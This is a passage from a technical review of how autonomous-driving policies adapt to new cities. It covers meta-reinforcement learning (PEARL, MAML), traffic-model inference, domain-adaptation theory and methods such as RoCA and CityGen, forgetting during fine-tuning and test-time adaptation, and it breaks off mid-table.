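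Zhang and colleagues trained PEARL and MAML on eight environments from each family. They then tested them on 10,000 environments, along with a third policy that came from one original environment and continued ordinary training in each new one. A drive lasted at most 200 time steps. These are the crash rates, in per cent:

| Drives in the new environment | Hostile: fine-tuned | Hostile: MAML | Hostile: PEARL | Mixed: fine-tuned | Mixed: MAML | Mixed: PEARL |
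|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 59.1 | 52.6 | 50.4 | 60.3 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 22.5 | 7.3 | 51.9 | 32.6 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 24.9 | 0.099 | 49.5 | 36.7 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 27.3 | 0.077 | 49.8 | 34.5 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 0.015 | 48.2 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 36.9 | 0.0062 | 47.6 | 31.8 | 5.2 |

After ten drives, PEARL is far safer than the other two. The 0.0062% crash rate is about one crash in 16,000 drives, so the exact figure may be based on very few crashes. The 5.2% crash rate among mixed drivers is high for a car, but the original policy also crashed in about 4% of drives in its own environment. The policies in that family set steering and acceleration directly, without a safety check.

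The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from inferring $z$, because PEARL trained on eight environments, the fine-tuned policy trained on one, and no policy trained on all eight without a latent variable. The "traffic cultures" in the mixed family are also rather alike, because every car had the same chance of being each type. With 20 cars on the road, between five and nine would be aggressive about three-quarters of the time. An environment would represent a city where most drivers are aggressive only by chance.

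### Why MAML failed here but worked in heavier traffic

Zhang and colleagues' explanation for MAML's poor results is that its update involves only the reward function. The reward function was the same in all environments of a family, so on this account the update couldn't register differences in how traffic responds. But the probability of a drive $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

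and the transition function $T$ determines which drives occur and what return they earn. It drops out of the gradient of $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ because it doesn't contain $\theta$, but the policy gradient is still an average over drives in that particular traffic. If an attacker makes a certain lane change end in a crash more often, the advantage of that action falls and the gradient changes, even with an identical reward function. Finn and colleagues define MAML's loss as this kind of average over a task's own transitions, and they allow any part of the environment to vary between tasks.

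The results for mixed drivers also contradict the explanation. The reward function was the same in all those environments too, yet one drive cut MAML's crash rate from 50.4% to 32.6%.

A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. MAML learns about other drivers only through their effect on the return, so a driver who closes a gap without reducing the reward has almost no effect on the update. PEARL's encoder receives the next state directly, so it can still use the driver's behaviour.

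Too little data probably explains part of the failure. A gradient from a single drive is about 4.5 times as noisy as one from 20 runs, the fewest Finn and colleagues used. A crash also shortens the drive, leaving even less data. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues blame insufficient exploration. If the policy never tries braking early when an attacker approaches, its drives contain no evidence that doing so would help.

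MAML did adapt in the lane-change study by Ye and colleagues, where each update used 512 steps and the PPO inner loop made ten passes over them. Zhang and colleagues describe their inner loop only as a policy gradient. Ye and colleagues' task was also easier, because their policy only chose manoeuvres, a safety module backed it up, and the other drivers all behaved alike. In the mixed-driver test, the policy had to steer among three kinds of driver without a safety module.

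The two studies differed less in their total amount of data. Ten drives give up to 2,000 steps, not far below the 2,560 in Ye and colleagues' five updates, yet MAML's crash rate in hostile traffic was still rising at that point. Noise in each update, the inner-loop algorithm and the harder task therefore seem more likely causes than the total amount of data, but neither study varied these factors separately.

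MAML's objective also doesn't require an update to help in every task. Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, trained simulated robots to run at various target speeds. One update made the starting policy clearly worse at a range of speeds where it already did as well as it could. Adding a constraint against this to the objective brought no significant improvement in early experiments. Such losses on individual tasks can only partly explain the hostile-traffic result, because on average the robots still improved, while Zhang and colleagues' MAML policy got worse.

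### Crashes before adaptation

PEARL's crash rate on its first drive was 59.1% in hostile traffic, more than four times that of the fine-tuned policy. If each rate in the table applies to the next drive, a car using PEARL would average 0.67 crashes over its first ten drives, nearly all in the first two. The fine-tuned policy would reach the same total only around its fifth drive. Among mixed drivers, PEARL would average more than one crash over its first four drives. On a real road, the car would need another driver or a separate safety system during these early drives.

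Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, compare the policy before adaptation to a car's factory setting, which has to be safe in any country where somebody buys the car. They proposed PEARL+, which adds a term to PEARL's training objective:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[R(z)\big].$$

$R(z)$ is the return in a training task when $z$ is sampled from the prior, so the policy also has to drive well when $z$ is a random guess. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this return counts relative to the return after adaptation. A second critic estimates returns for the random guesses.

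The test was a merge onto a single-lane motorway, with 30 to 50 vehicles per kilometre travelling at 50 to 70 mph. The driver behind the gap slowed down if that would open enough space and otherwise ignored the merging car.

| Drives in the new traffic | Fine-tuned | MAML | PEARL | PEARL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% | 19.0% | 27.48% | about 0.04% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 15.3% | 0.86% | about 0% |
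| 3 | 14.1% | 18.3% | 0.12% | about 0% |

With no local data, PEARL+ crashed less often than PEARL did after three drives. Most of PEARL's early crashes in this test must therefore come from acting on an arbitrary value of $z$ rather than from lacking information about local traffic. Much of its large improvement after one drive is a recovery from that bad start. The same may be true of the hostile-traffic results, although PEARL ended up far below the other policies there.

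Local data still helped PEARL+ a little. In a separate comparison over four training runs, its average return rose from 58 before adaptation to 70 afterward, while PEARL's rose from −33 to 67.

The 0.04% figure is probably optimistic. In the same comparison, PEARL+ crashed in 0.86% of drives before adaptation, and in a test of different weights it crashed in 2.5% at $\alpha = 0.1$, the value that Wen and colleagues recommend. Both figures are well above their safety target of 0.1%. With a weight of 5, the policy almost never crashed before adaptation but crashed in 11.8% of drives afterwards, because it no longer adapted properly.

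Rakelly and colleagues found that PEARL did significantly worse when the encoder trained on old transitions instead of recent ones from the current policy. An encoder that has only processed the policy's own driving might make wrong inferences from recordings of a human driving in the new city. Engineers who fill the context with such recordings, perhaps because it seems safer, would probably have to include human drives in the encoder's training.

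Both driving studies drew their test and training environments from the same distribution, so new values of density or driver mix lay within the range that the encoder had trained on. Outside this range, PEARL's formula for combining evidence could be dangerous. The terms $1/\sigma_n^2$ are all positive, so the belief gets narrower with every transition, even if no value of $z$ fits the local traffic. The policy could then act on a precise but wrong description. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) tries to improve this family of methods on tasks outside the training distribution, though not specifically for driving.

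### Calibrating a traffic model from other cars

A planner can also infer how the surrounding cars will react and test its options against that prediction. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaptiveDriver, which does this by extending the rule-based planner PDM. PDM assumes that other cars keep their present speed, while AdaptiveDriver uses IDM to simulate how they react to each proposed path.

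A network called BehaviorNet chooses the IDM parameters from two seconds of every nearby vehicle's movement and the lanes within 100 metres. Its training targets came from a grid search for the parameters that best reproduced the vehicles' positions in each nuPlan recording. The researchers grouped these parameters into 16 clusters, some roughly "aggressive" or "passive", and BehaviorNet picks one cluster for the whole scene. It needs no reward or trial drive, so AdaptiveDriver has no dangerous first drive like PEARL's. BehaviorNet adds only 17 milliseconds to PDM's 232-millisecond planning time.

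Vasudevan and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters per city. The last column applies the IDM's desired gap, $s_0 + vT$, to steady traffic at 8 m/s:

| City | Standing gap $s_0$ | Headway $T$ | Desired gap at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 6.0 m |
| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 13.0 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 14.5 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 5.0 m |

The paper concludes that Boston drivers tailgate more than Pittsburgh drivers, but the fitted parameters imply the opposite at any speed above 1 m/s. The conclusion does match a separate measurement of the gap between the recording car and the car ahead, but that gap partly depends on how the recording car's own drivers drove. The fitted values are therefore better treated as settings that reproduce positions in a simulator than as a description of each city's driving habits.

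To test AdaptiveDriver in new cities, the researchers left one city at a time out of BehaviorNet's training. These are nuPlan scores, out of 100, in traffic that reacts to the car:

| Test city | PDM | AdaptiveDriver, city left out | AdaptiveDriver, all four cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 95.21 | 97.21 | 97.25 |
| Singapore | 94.15 | 95.12 | 95.20 or 95.30 |
| Pittsburgh | 90.59 | 92.02 | 92.42 |
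| Boston | 94.45 | 96.23 | 96.44 |

The paper gives two figures for Singapore. Leaving a city out of training lowered AdaptiveDriver's score by at most 0.4 points, and it still beat PDM in every city. Only BehaviorNet could be affected by a missing city, though, because the rest of the planner consists of hand-written rules. PDM's scores show that those rules already work well in all four cities.

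The reactive test is also a weak test of adaptation to local habits. The simulator gives its cars one fixed set of IDM parameters, so they don't drive in Boston the way local drivers do. AdaptiveDriver may beat PDM on this test simply because it predicts that other cars will react. The paper doesn't include a version with the same IDM parameters everywhere, which would have shown how much the inference adds. Using the best-fitting parameters for each recording instead of BehaviorNet's predictions raised the overall score by only 0.12 points.

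Better evidence comes from nuPlan's harder scenarios with replayed cars, which can't react but do follow the paths real local drivers took. PDM scored 65.07 on these, while AdaptiveDriver scored 70.11 when BehaviorNet chose among the four cities' parameters and 73.25 when it chose among the 16 clusters. Matching the individual scene therefore added about 3 points over matching the city, which is consistent with the large differences between drivers within Shanghai.

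AdaptiveDriver's traffic model has the IDM's weaknesses. Its simulated cars can't change lanes or make room for a merge, and a parked vehicle can bring them to a halt. All cars in a scene share one set of parameters, although the outcome of a merge depends on one particular driver. BehaviorNet uses only the last two seconds of observations, so a car that has driven in a city for a month has no better estimate of local traffic behaviour than one that has just arrived.

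### Inferring the style of each driver

Planning methods can treat each driver's habits as a separate hidden quantity. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017) examined how much a car on a motorway gains from this. Estimating habits during the drive helped greatly when they were correlated, presumably because the car could then infer one habit from another, for example that a driver who follows closely is also less likely to make room. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) used the same idea for a car that had to cross a four-lane motorway within a set distance. The simulated vehicles always braked in time, so the study couldn't show whether better inference prevents crashes.

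Reinforcement learning can also use such estimates. *PLAN-S* (2026) describes earlier methods in which a network compresses each surrounding driver's recent path into a style vector, without style labels, and the driving policy receives these vectors as part of its input. A separate vector for each driver is closer to what merging requires than a single $z$ for all the traffic.

Other recent systems infer driving style for different purposes. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates from a driver's path how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests, and uses this to predict where the driver will go. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) assigns each vehicle to one of three style clusters based on its recent motion, to make simulated background traffic more realistic. In *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), the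 policy does receive a style as input, ranging from conservative to aggressive. That style controls how the car itself drives and stays fixed during each simulated drive, so somebody would still have to choose the style that suits the local traffic.

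## Domain adaptation with data from the new place

A policy that infers a description of the local traffic can only choose among behaviours it learned in training. If driving in the new city requires a behaviour missing from the source data, the policy's parameters have to change. Domain adaptation changes them using data from the target city, and its methods differ mainly in how much of that data needs labels. For a driving policy, the label is usually the path that a human driver took in the same scene. A car can record this path automatically, but somebody still has to drive it around the new city and process the recordings.

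| Method | Data from the new city | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Recorded drives with the driver's path, or maps and routes with a reward | Training continues on the local scenes |
| Feature alignment | Camera images without labels | Training makes the network's internal features statistically alike in both cities |
| Image translation or generation | Camera images without labels | Labelled source scenes get the look of the new city |
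| Active learning | Many unlabelled images, and labels for a few of them | An algorithm picks the scenes to label, and fine-tuning follows |

### A bound on the error in the new city

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound that separates what unlabelled data can fix from what it can't. It applies to a choice between two actions. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of wrong decisions that policy $h$ makes in the source and target cities. Then

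$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

$D$ is the distance between the two cities, defined as the largest difference between how often two policies disagree in one city and how often they disagree in the other, over all pairs of policies that the network could represent. Estimating $D$ takes no labels because the policies are compared only with each other. $\lambda$ is the best joint error, the lowest sum of the errors in the two cities that a single policy can reach.

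To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the policy with the lowest joint error. In the target city, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher there than in the source city, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Ordinary training lowers the first term, and feature alignment lowers the second. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the target city, and alignment can increase $\lambda$.

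### Where alignment fails

On a two-way road with lanes 3.5 m wide, a car should be 1.75 m to the right of the centre line in Boston and 1.75 m to the left of it in Singapore. If alignment has made the features of such a street in each city identical, a policy with labels only from Boston will keep right in Singapore, facing the oncoming traffic.

Adding labelled drives from Singapore doesn't solve the problem while the features stay identical. If half the drives come from each city and the policy outputs a position $y$, measured to the right of the centre line, its average squared error is

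$$\tfrac12 (y - 1.75)^2 + \tfrac12 (y + 1.75)^2 = y^2 + 3.06.$$

The minimum is at $y = 0$, so the policy drives on the centre line, which is wrong in both cities. If four-fifths of the drives come from Boston, the minimum moves to 1.05 m to the right, which is still in the oncoming lane in Singapore. A planner that chooses among several candidate paths avoids the averaging, but it has no information for choosing the correct side.

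The bound describes the same failure if the policy only chooses between left and right. Before alignment, a policy can recognise the city by its look and keep to the correct side in both, so $\lambda$ is 0. However, $D$ is 1, because "always keep right" and "keep right in Boston, left in Singapore" agree everywhere in Boston and nowhere in Singapore. After alignment, $D$ is 0 and a policy trained in Boston makes no errors there. But every decision that is correct in Boston is wrong in Singapore, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the policy is always wrong in Singapore. Alignment lowers $D$ by 1 and raises $\lambda$ by 1, which leaves their sum unchanged.

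A difference in traffic density can cause problems even if the correct actions are the same in both cities. Suppose 10% of scenes in Boston and 50% of scenes in Singapore are congested. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, only 10% of the Singapore scenes can have the features of congestion, so at least 40% of the Singapore scenes are congested but have the features of light traffic.

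Open-loop tests are poor at detecting a planner that would drive on the wrong side of the road. They start each plan in the lane where the human driver was, and most planners define a path relative to the car's position. On a straight street in Singapore, "continue straight ahead" is correct for a car that is already on the left. The error appears mostly at turns, because a right turn is tight in Boston and wide in Singapore.

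### Feature alignment on real roads and recordings

An early success was *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), in which Bewley, Rigley and colleagues at the British company Wayve trained a lane-following policy on about 60,000 labelled images from a cartoon-like simulator and 58,000 unlabelled ones from a real road. Each kind of image had its own encoder, which converted it into a shared feature space, and the policy computed the steering from these features. Decoders turned the features back into images of either kind. Training required an image translated into the other kind and back to come out unchanged. It also compared the content of each image before and after translation, and used a second network to make the translations look more genuine.

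On a 250-metre private lane at 10 km/h, the car drove 3 km without an intervention by the safety driver. A version with plain feature alignment needed an intervention every 15 m, more often than driving straight ahead (every 23 m), although both of these figures come from a single lap. On recordings, however, plain alignment had the lower average steering error, at 0.032 of the maximum angle against 0.081 for the policy that drove 3 km.

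Plain alignment matches only the overall distributions, so it could pair left bends on the real road with right bends in the simulator. Translating whole images makes such mistakes less likely and easier to spot. When Bewley and colleagues tested the policy on side streets in Cambridge, it drove well only where the translation was correct. If the translation turned a car into a footpath, the safety driver had to intervene. They had modelled the simulated town's layout on the real streets, so presumably the correct action was the same in both and $\lambda$ was small.

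*RAP* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses simple drawn scenes instead of photorealistic ones, and aligns the features of the drawn scenes with those of real images. It came first on four driving benchmarks, including NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but these don't separately test how well a policy handles a move to a new city.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested alignment from Boston to Singapore. Their planners are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The researchers measured the difference between the two cities' features by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are the same. They trained the planners with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The labels came only from Boston. These are the average displacement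 errors in Singapore, in metres:

| Planner | Unadapted | LoRA | LoRA and MMD | MMD alone | MoLaRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 4.510 | 4.275 | 4.284 | 9.657 | 4.251 |
| Qwen2-VL | 5.020 | 4.730 | 4.760 | 10.156 | 4.634 |
| PaliGemma2 | 4.450 | 4.620 | 4.650 | 10.054 | 4.190 |

Adding alignment to LoRA made every planner slightly worse, and the same happened in a second test from Pittsburgh to Miami. The differences are only 1 to 3 cm, so the safest conclusion is that alignment didn't help. MMD alone had very high errors, but it had no driving loss to keep its paths sensible, so those errors are weak evidence about alignment. It also had the smallest gap between the two cities, because LFM2-VL's error in Boston had risen to about 8 m.

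Cui and colleagues propose MoLaRx, which aligns only part of the network. They ran a planner on a Singapore scene, replaced the activations of one layer with those from a similar Boston scene, and measured how far the planned path moved, testing image and text inputs separately. MoLaRx then aligns the layers where images mattered most, applies LoRA to those where text mattered most, and leaves the rest unchanged.

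MoLaRx had the lowest error of all the adaptation methods, but it improved on plain LoRA by only 2 to 43 cm, on errors of more than 4 m. In the transfer from Pittsburgh to Miami, the unadapted Qwen2-VL planner had a slightly lower error than MoLaRx (4.953 m against 4.983 m). Its stated aim of making a planner produce the same path for matching scenes in Boston and Singapore is also questionable, because the same path is right on a straight road but wrong for most turns.

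Self-supervised pretraining on images from the new city also needs no labels, though its results on nuScenes were erratic.

### RoCA and its codebook of driving behaviour

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2025) adapts a planner by comparing new scenes with a stored collection of driving behaviours. It adds a module to an existing camera-based planner, either SparseDrive or VAD. The planner first turns camera images into tokens, which are vectors that describe the situation of the car and each nearby road user.

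RoCA's codebook contains 7,168 basis tokens, each paired with a trajectory from recorded human driving. The trajectories form 112 groups of 64 similar ones. Sixteen groups cover the car's own left turns, 16 cover its right turns and 16 cover driving straight on. The other 64 groups cover the movements of other road users. Training adjusts each basis token until it represents the kind of scene in which its trajectory is appropriate.

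For a new scene with token $e$, a small network picks a group $c$. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples and estimates its own uncertainty, then computes a path:

$$\hat p = \bar w_c + \kappa(e,B_c)\,\kappa(B_c,B_c)^{-1}\,(W_c - \bar w_c),$$

$$\sigma^2 = \kappa(e,e) - \kappa(e,B_c)\,\kappa(B_c,B_c)^{-1}\,\kappa(B_c,e) + \sigma_0^2.$$

$B_c$ contains the group's basis tokens, $W_c$ contains their trajectories, and $\bar w_c$ is the average trajectory. The kernel $\kappa$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical tokens to 0 for very different ones. $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty, and $\sigma_0^2$ is a small noise term.

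Suppose a group has only two trajectories, left turns that end 8 m and 12 m to the side, and their basis tokens have almost no similarity to each other. A scene with similarity 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second gets a path that ends at about $10 - 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 8.4$ m, with an uncertainty of about $1 - 0.81 - 0.01 = 0.18$. A scene with similarity 0.1 to both gets the average turn of 10 m and an uncertainty of 0.98. In an unfamiliar scene, RoCA therefore predicts the typical manoeuvre with high uncertainty.

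Training in the source city has three stages. First, the base planner trains alone for about 24 hours on two processors. The codebook and Gaussian process then train for three hours while the planner stays fixed. Finally, the planner trains for another ten hours with the Gaussian process as a teacher. Engineers can then remove the Gaussian process, so it adds no computing time in the car. If they keep it to predict paths directly, SparseDrive takes 167 milliseconds per plan instead of 133.

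In the new city, RoCA can work in four ways:

- With labels, the planner learns from the recorded paths and from the Gaussian process together.
- Without labels, the Gaussian process supplies the paths that the planner learns to copy.
- In active learning, its uncertainty determines which scenes people should label.
- In online mode, the planner would adapt from its video stream during the drive.

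The paper describes the online mode but reports no test of it. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tested adaptation without labels during driving, which lowered SparseDrive's error by 0.07 to 0.16 m in three Singapore districts.

The teaching loss divides each error by $\sigma^2$, so the planner follows the Gaussian process less closely where the process's predictions are more uncertain. It makes sense to rely less on a teacher's uncertain predictions, but the paper wrongly describes the loss as giving uncertain cases more importance.

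The main cross-city test used nuScenes. These are open-loop results in Singapore for planners trained in Boston:

| Training | SparseDrive, L2 | SparseDrive, collisions | VAD, L2 | VAD, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.904 m | 0.174% | 1.245 m | 0.430% |
| Boston only, with RoCA | 0.791 m | 0.154% | 1.178 m | 0.211% |
| RoCA adaptation without labels | 0.711 m | 0.132% | 1.025 m | 0.192% |
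| Ordinary fine-tuning with labels | 0.544 m | 0.114% | 1.193 m | 0.263% |
| RoCA adaptation with labels | 0.492 m | 0.096% | 0.946 m | 0.178% |

For SparseDrive, most of the improvement comes from the local labels. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the error by 0.36 m, and RoCA cut it by another 0.05 m. For VAD, ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped, and RoCA did better without labels than fine-tuning did with them. The collision rates are less informative because the validation set has about 6,000 samples for both cities together, so SparseDrive's rates correspond to at most about ten collisions before adaptation and six after. The paper also reports gains when adapting from Singapore to Boston, but its figures for the full test and for a test of turns only are identical, so at least one set must be wrong.

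In the Boston-to-Singapore test of turns, adaptation without labels lowered SparseDrive's error from 1.061 m to 0.800 m, close to the 0.785 m reached by fine-tuning with labels. This is surprising if the codebook contains only Boston trajectories, since the Gaussian process would then be training the model on Boston's turns. Yasarla and colleagues say that the trajectories come from human driving data such as nuScenes, which also covers Singapore, but they don't say whether they left the target city out of the codebook.

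Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2026) presented newer results for *RoCA* at ICML. With another planner, ORION, RoCA raised the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive from 77.74 to 80.38. When a planner trained in this simulator was tested on real nuScenes recordings, its L2 error was 0.98 m without RoCA and 0.68 m with RoCA's source training. Adaptation lowered the error to 0.52 m without labels and 0.44 m with them. The closed-loop test did not involve a change of city, so RoCA's cross-city results are still all open-loop.

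### Choosing which scenes to label

If labelling is expensive, a company can label only the scenes from which the planner would learn most. Yasarla and colleagues compared random selection with choosing the scenes for which the Gaussian process was least certain. They fine-tuned SparseDrive, trained in Boston, on small shares of the Singapore training data, with these L2 errors:

| Fine-tuning method | Selection | 5% labelled | 10% labelled | 15% labelled |
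|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.891 m | 0.839 m | 0.823 m |
| Ordinary | Most uncertain | 0.828 m | 0.815 m | 0.793 m |
| RoCA | Random | 0.707 m | 0.656 m | 0.633 m |
| RoCA | Most uncertain | 0.673 m | 0.604 m | 0.561 m |

With RoCA, choosing 10% of the scenes by uncertainty worked better than choosing 15% at random. At 15%, the error was nearly as low as with ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels. Labeling a random 5% improved little on using no labels, which already gave an error of 0.711 m.

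Selecting scenes by uncertainty can miss those where the correct action has changed. The formula for $\sigma^2$ contains the tokens but not the trajectories, so it only measures how unfamiliar a scene looks. A plain two-way street in Singapore may have low uncertainty because it resembles many streets in Boston, even though the car must drive on the other side. Engineers could add such scenes by hand, or look for places where local drivers' recorded paths differ most from the planner's.

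### Generating scenes with the look of the new city

Another approach keeps the labels but changes the camera images. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes labelled scenes from Singapore and generates new images of them in the style of Boston. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image.

Two inputs guide the generator. The first is a drawing of the lane lines and of boxes around the road users, projected into each camera's view. It fixes where the lanes and road users appear, so the original labels remain valid. The second is a caption describing the city's style, including details such as buildings, plants and light. A vision-language model writes these captions for unlabelled Boston videos, and the generator receives one for each new scene.

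Qian and colleagues built CityTransfer-Bench from nuScenes to test the method. Models train on data from three Singapore districts and are scored in Boston on object detection, road mapping and planning. Each model trained first on the generated scenes and then on the real Singapore scenes.

| Training data | Detection (mAP, higher is better) | Road mapping (IoU, higher is better) | Planning, L2 | Planning, collisions |
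|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 m | 0.442% |
| Singapore, with simple image enhancement | 11.39 | 45.60 | 1.034 m | 0.353% |
| Singapore, with CityGen | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 m | 0.350% |
| Singapore, with CityGen using Singapore captions | 11.24 | 46.12 | 1.169 m | 0.436% |
| Real data from both cities | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.871 m | 0.373% |

CityGen improved planning much less than perception in relative terms. It improved detection by 28% and road mapping by 17%, but lowered planning error by only 6%. However, it closed 35% of the gap in planning error to a model trained on real data from both cities, which is between the 46% it closed in detection and the 23% in road mapping.

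The fall in the collision rate is weak evidence. Simple image enhancement achieved almost the same rate, and CityGen's rate was even lower, 0.333%, with half the real training data. Both rates are below the rate for real data from both cities, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the variation.

A generated scene keeps Singapore's lanes and traffic, so it shows Boston-looking streets where everyone drives on the left. This doesn't harm a detector, because a car looks much the same on either side of the road, but it could harm a planner by weakening the link between a city's look and the correct side to drive on. The planning results can't show how much this matters, because open-loop tests start the car on the correct side. The generated scenes also add none of Boston's junctions, traffic densities or driving habits.

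### Mirroring images for the other driving side

Flipping a camera image from left to right and reversing the sign of the steering angle turns an example of driving on the right into a valid example of driving on the left. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tried this for a move from the United States to Australia in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*. They used PilotNet, an early network that computes a steering angle from one camera image, and a deeper network called ResNet. Their fine-tuning data was 30,000 images from about five hours of driving on Australian highways.

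| Training | PilotNet, squared error | ResNet, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Flipped American images | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| American images, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Flipped American images, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Local data made by far the biggest difference. If the angles are in degrees, fine-tuning cut PilotNet's typical steering error from about 18.5° to 2.0°, and flipping the earlier training data lowered it to 1.9°. The correlation between predicted and recorded angles was still only 0.44, so the error is probably low largely because drivers steer so little on a highway.

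Without fine-tuning, flipping made both networks much worse. Mehraban and colleagues attribute this to features that make no sense when mirrored, such as signs and lettering. However, they mention flipping the images but not changing the sign of the steering angles. If they left the angles unchanged, the networks would have learned to steer right on left-hand bends. The flipped networks' negative correlations, −0.47 and −0.55, would fit this explanation, and fine-tuning could have corrected the error.

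Even correctly mirrored American recordings don't fully match Australian driving. The signs are still American, and their lettering is reversed. The two countries' traffic rules are only partly mirror images. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping. Mirroring turns this into a left turn on red, which Australian drivers may make only where a sign permits it. A flipped recording also keeps the American drivers' following distances and readiness to make room. Mirroring a map in a simulator avoids the reversed lettering, but not the differences in rules and habits.

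### Losing skill in the old city

Fine-tuning on local data can damage what the policy learned before, which researchers call forgetting. The gradient depends only on the new scenes, so nothing prevents an update from making the policy worse on the old ones. If two cities drive on opposite sides of the road and the policy can't tell them apart, some forgetting is unavoidable. Forgetting matters even to a company that never plans to return the car to the old city, because a few local drives contain hardly any emergencies, and the policy's ability to handle them comes mostly from its earlier training.

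In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for a planner trained in four areas, with a small add-on network for each area. The new places were a research campus, a suburb and an open park in Japan. They fine-tuned the planner on only 20 scenes, all from the suburb, with a reward calculated from the map and route, so they needed no recorded human drives. For each eight-second plan, they measured the largest sideways offset from the line of the lane where the plan starts. A plan that correctly follows a bend also has a large offset, so lower values aren't always better.

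Without fine-tuning, the average offset in the three new places was 12.4 m. Choosing the best of the four add-on networks for each scene, with hindsight, would have lowered it by only about 1 m. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect:

- Training on the 20 new scenes alone lowered the offset to as little as 4.0 m. But the offsets in the four old areas rose by a total of 38 m, or more than 9 m per area. This was despite a penalty for moving far from the original parameters.
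- Mixing in 200 scenes from the old areas, a method known as replay, gave 6.9 m in the new places and a total rise of only 0.9 m in the old ones.
- Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old areas, also reduced forgetting but left a higher offset in the new places.

Replay might work less well for a planner without location information, because mixing contradictory examples led to the centre line in the earlier example. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by switching on the matching add-on network for each old area. Keeping a separate copy of the policy for every city would also protect performance in the old cities, but the new city's copy could still lose its emergency skills.

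Some of the improvement required no data from the new places. The offset was largest in the open park, at 31.9 m. It fell to 11.1 m when the researchers rotated and bent lanes and removed lane boundaries in the old training scenes.

The new scenes contained no other road users, so these results don't measure adaptation to local traffic. They are also open-loop. When Li and colleagues tested related models in closed-loop simulation, fine-tuning on the three American cities in nuPlan lowered the driving score in Singapore from 0.858 to 0.598, and the share of drives that stayed on the road from 97% to 76%, even though it had reduced the planner's sideways offset there. Scores also fell when they left out each of the other cities instead of Singapore. These models had no data from the test city, so the planner fine-tuned on local scenes might do better, but nobody has yet tested it in closed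 loop.

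## Updating a model while it drives

Fine-tuning happens before the car goes back on the road. Unlike PEARL, test-time adaptation changes the policy's parameters during the drive, using the unlabelled data the car collects.

A car can get some evidence about its own errors without labels. Several models trained on the same data may give different predictions for the same scene, or a single model may spread its probability over many answers. The car can also check a prediction against what happened half a second later.

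### Disagreement between models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built an early planner around disagreement, called robust imitative planning (RIP). They trained several networks, each on a different random resample of the same recordings. Network $k$ gives a path $y$ in scene $x$ a log-likelihood $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, which is high if an expert driver would probably take that path. The networks tend to agree in familiar scenes because they learned from similar examples, but nothing in training makes them agree in unfamiliar ones. RIP chooses the path whose worst score is best, and measures disagreement by the variance of the scores:

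$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x), \qquad u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big].$$

Another term keeps the path heading for its goal. Suppose three networks give path A scores of −1, −9 and −8, and path B scores of −3, −3 and −4. The first network alone would choose A. RIP compares each path's lowest score, −9 for A and −4 for B, and chooses B. The variance of the scores is 12.7 for A and 0.2 for B.

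To test RIP, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of closed-loop tasks in the CARLA simulator. The planners learned from a rule-based driver in one simulated town, then had to handle road features that town lacked. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
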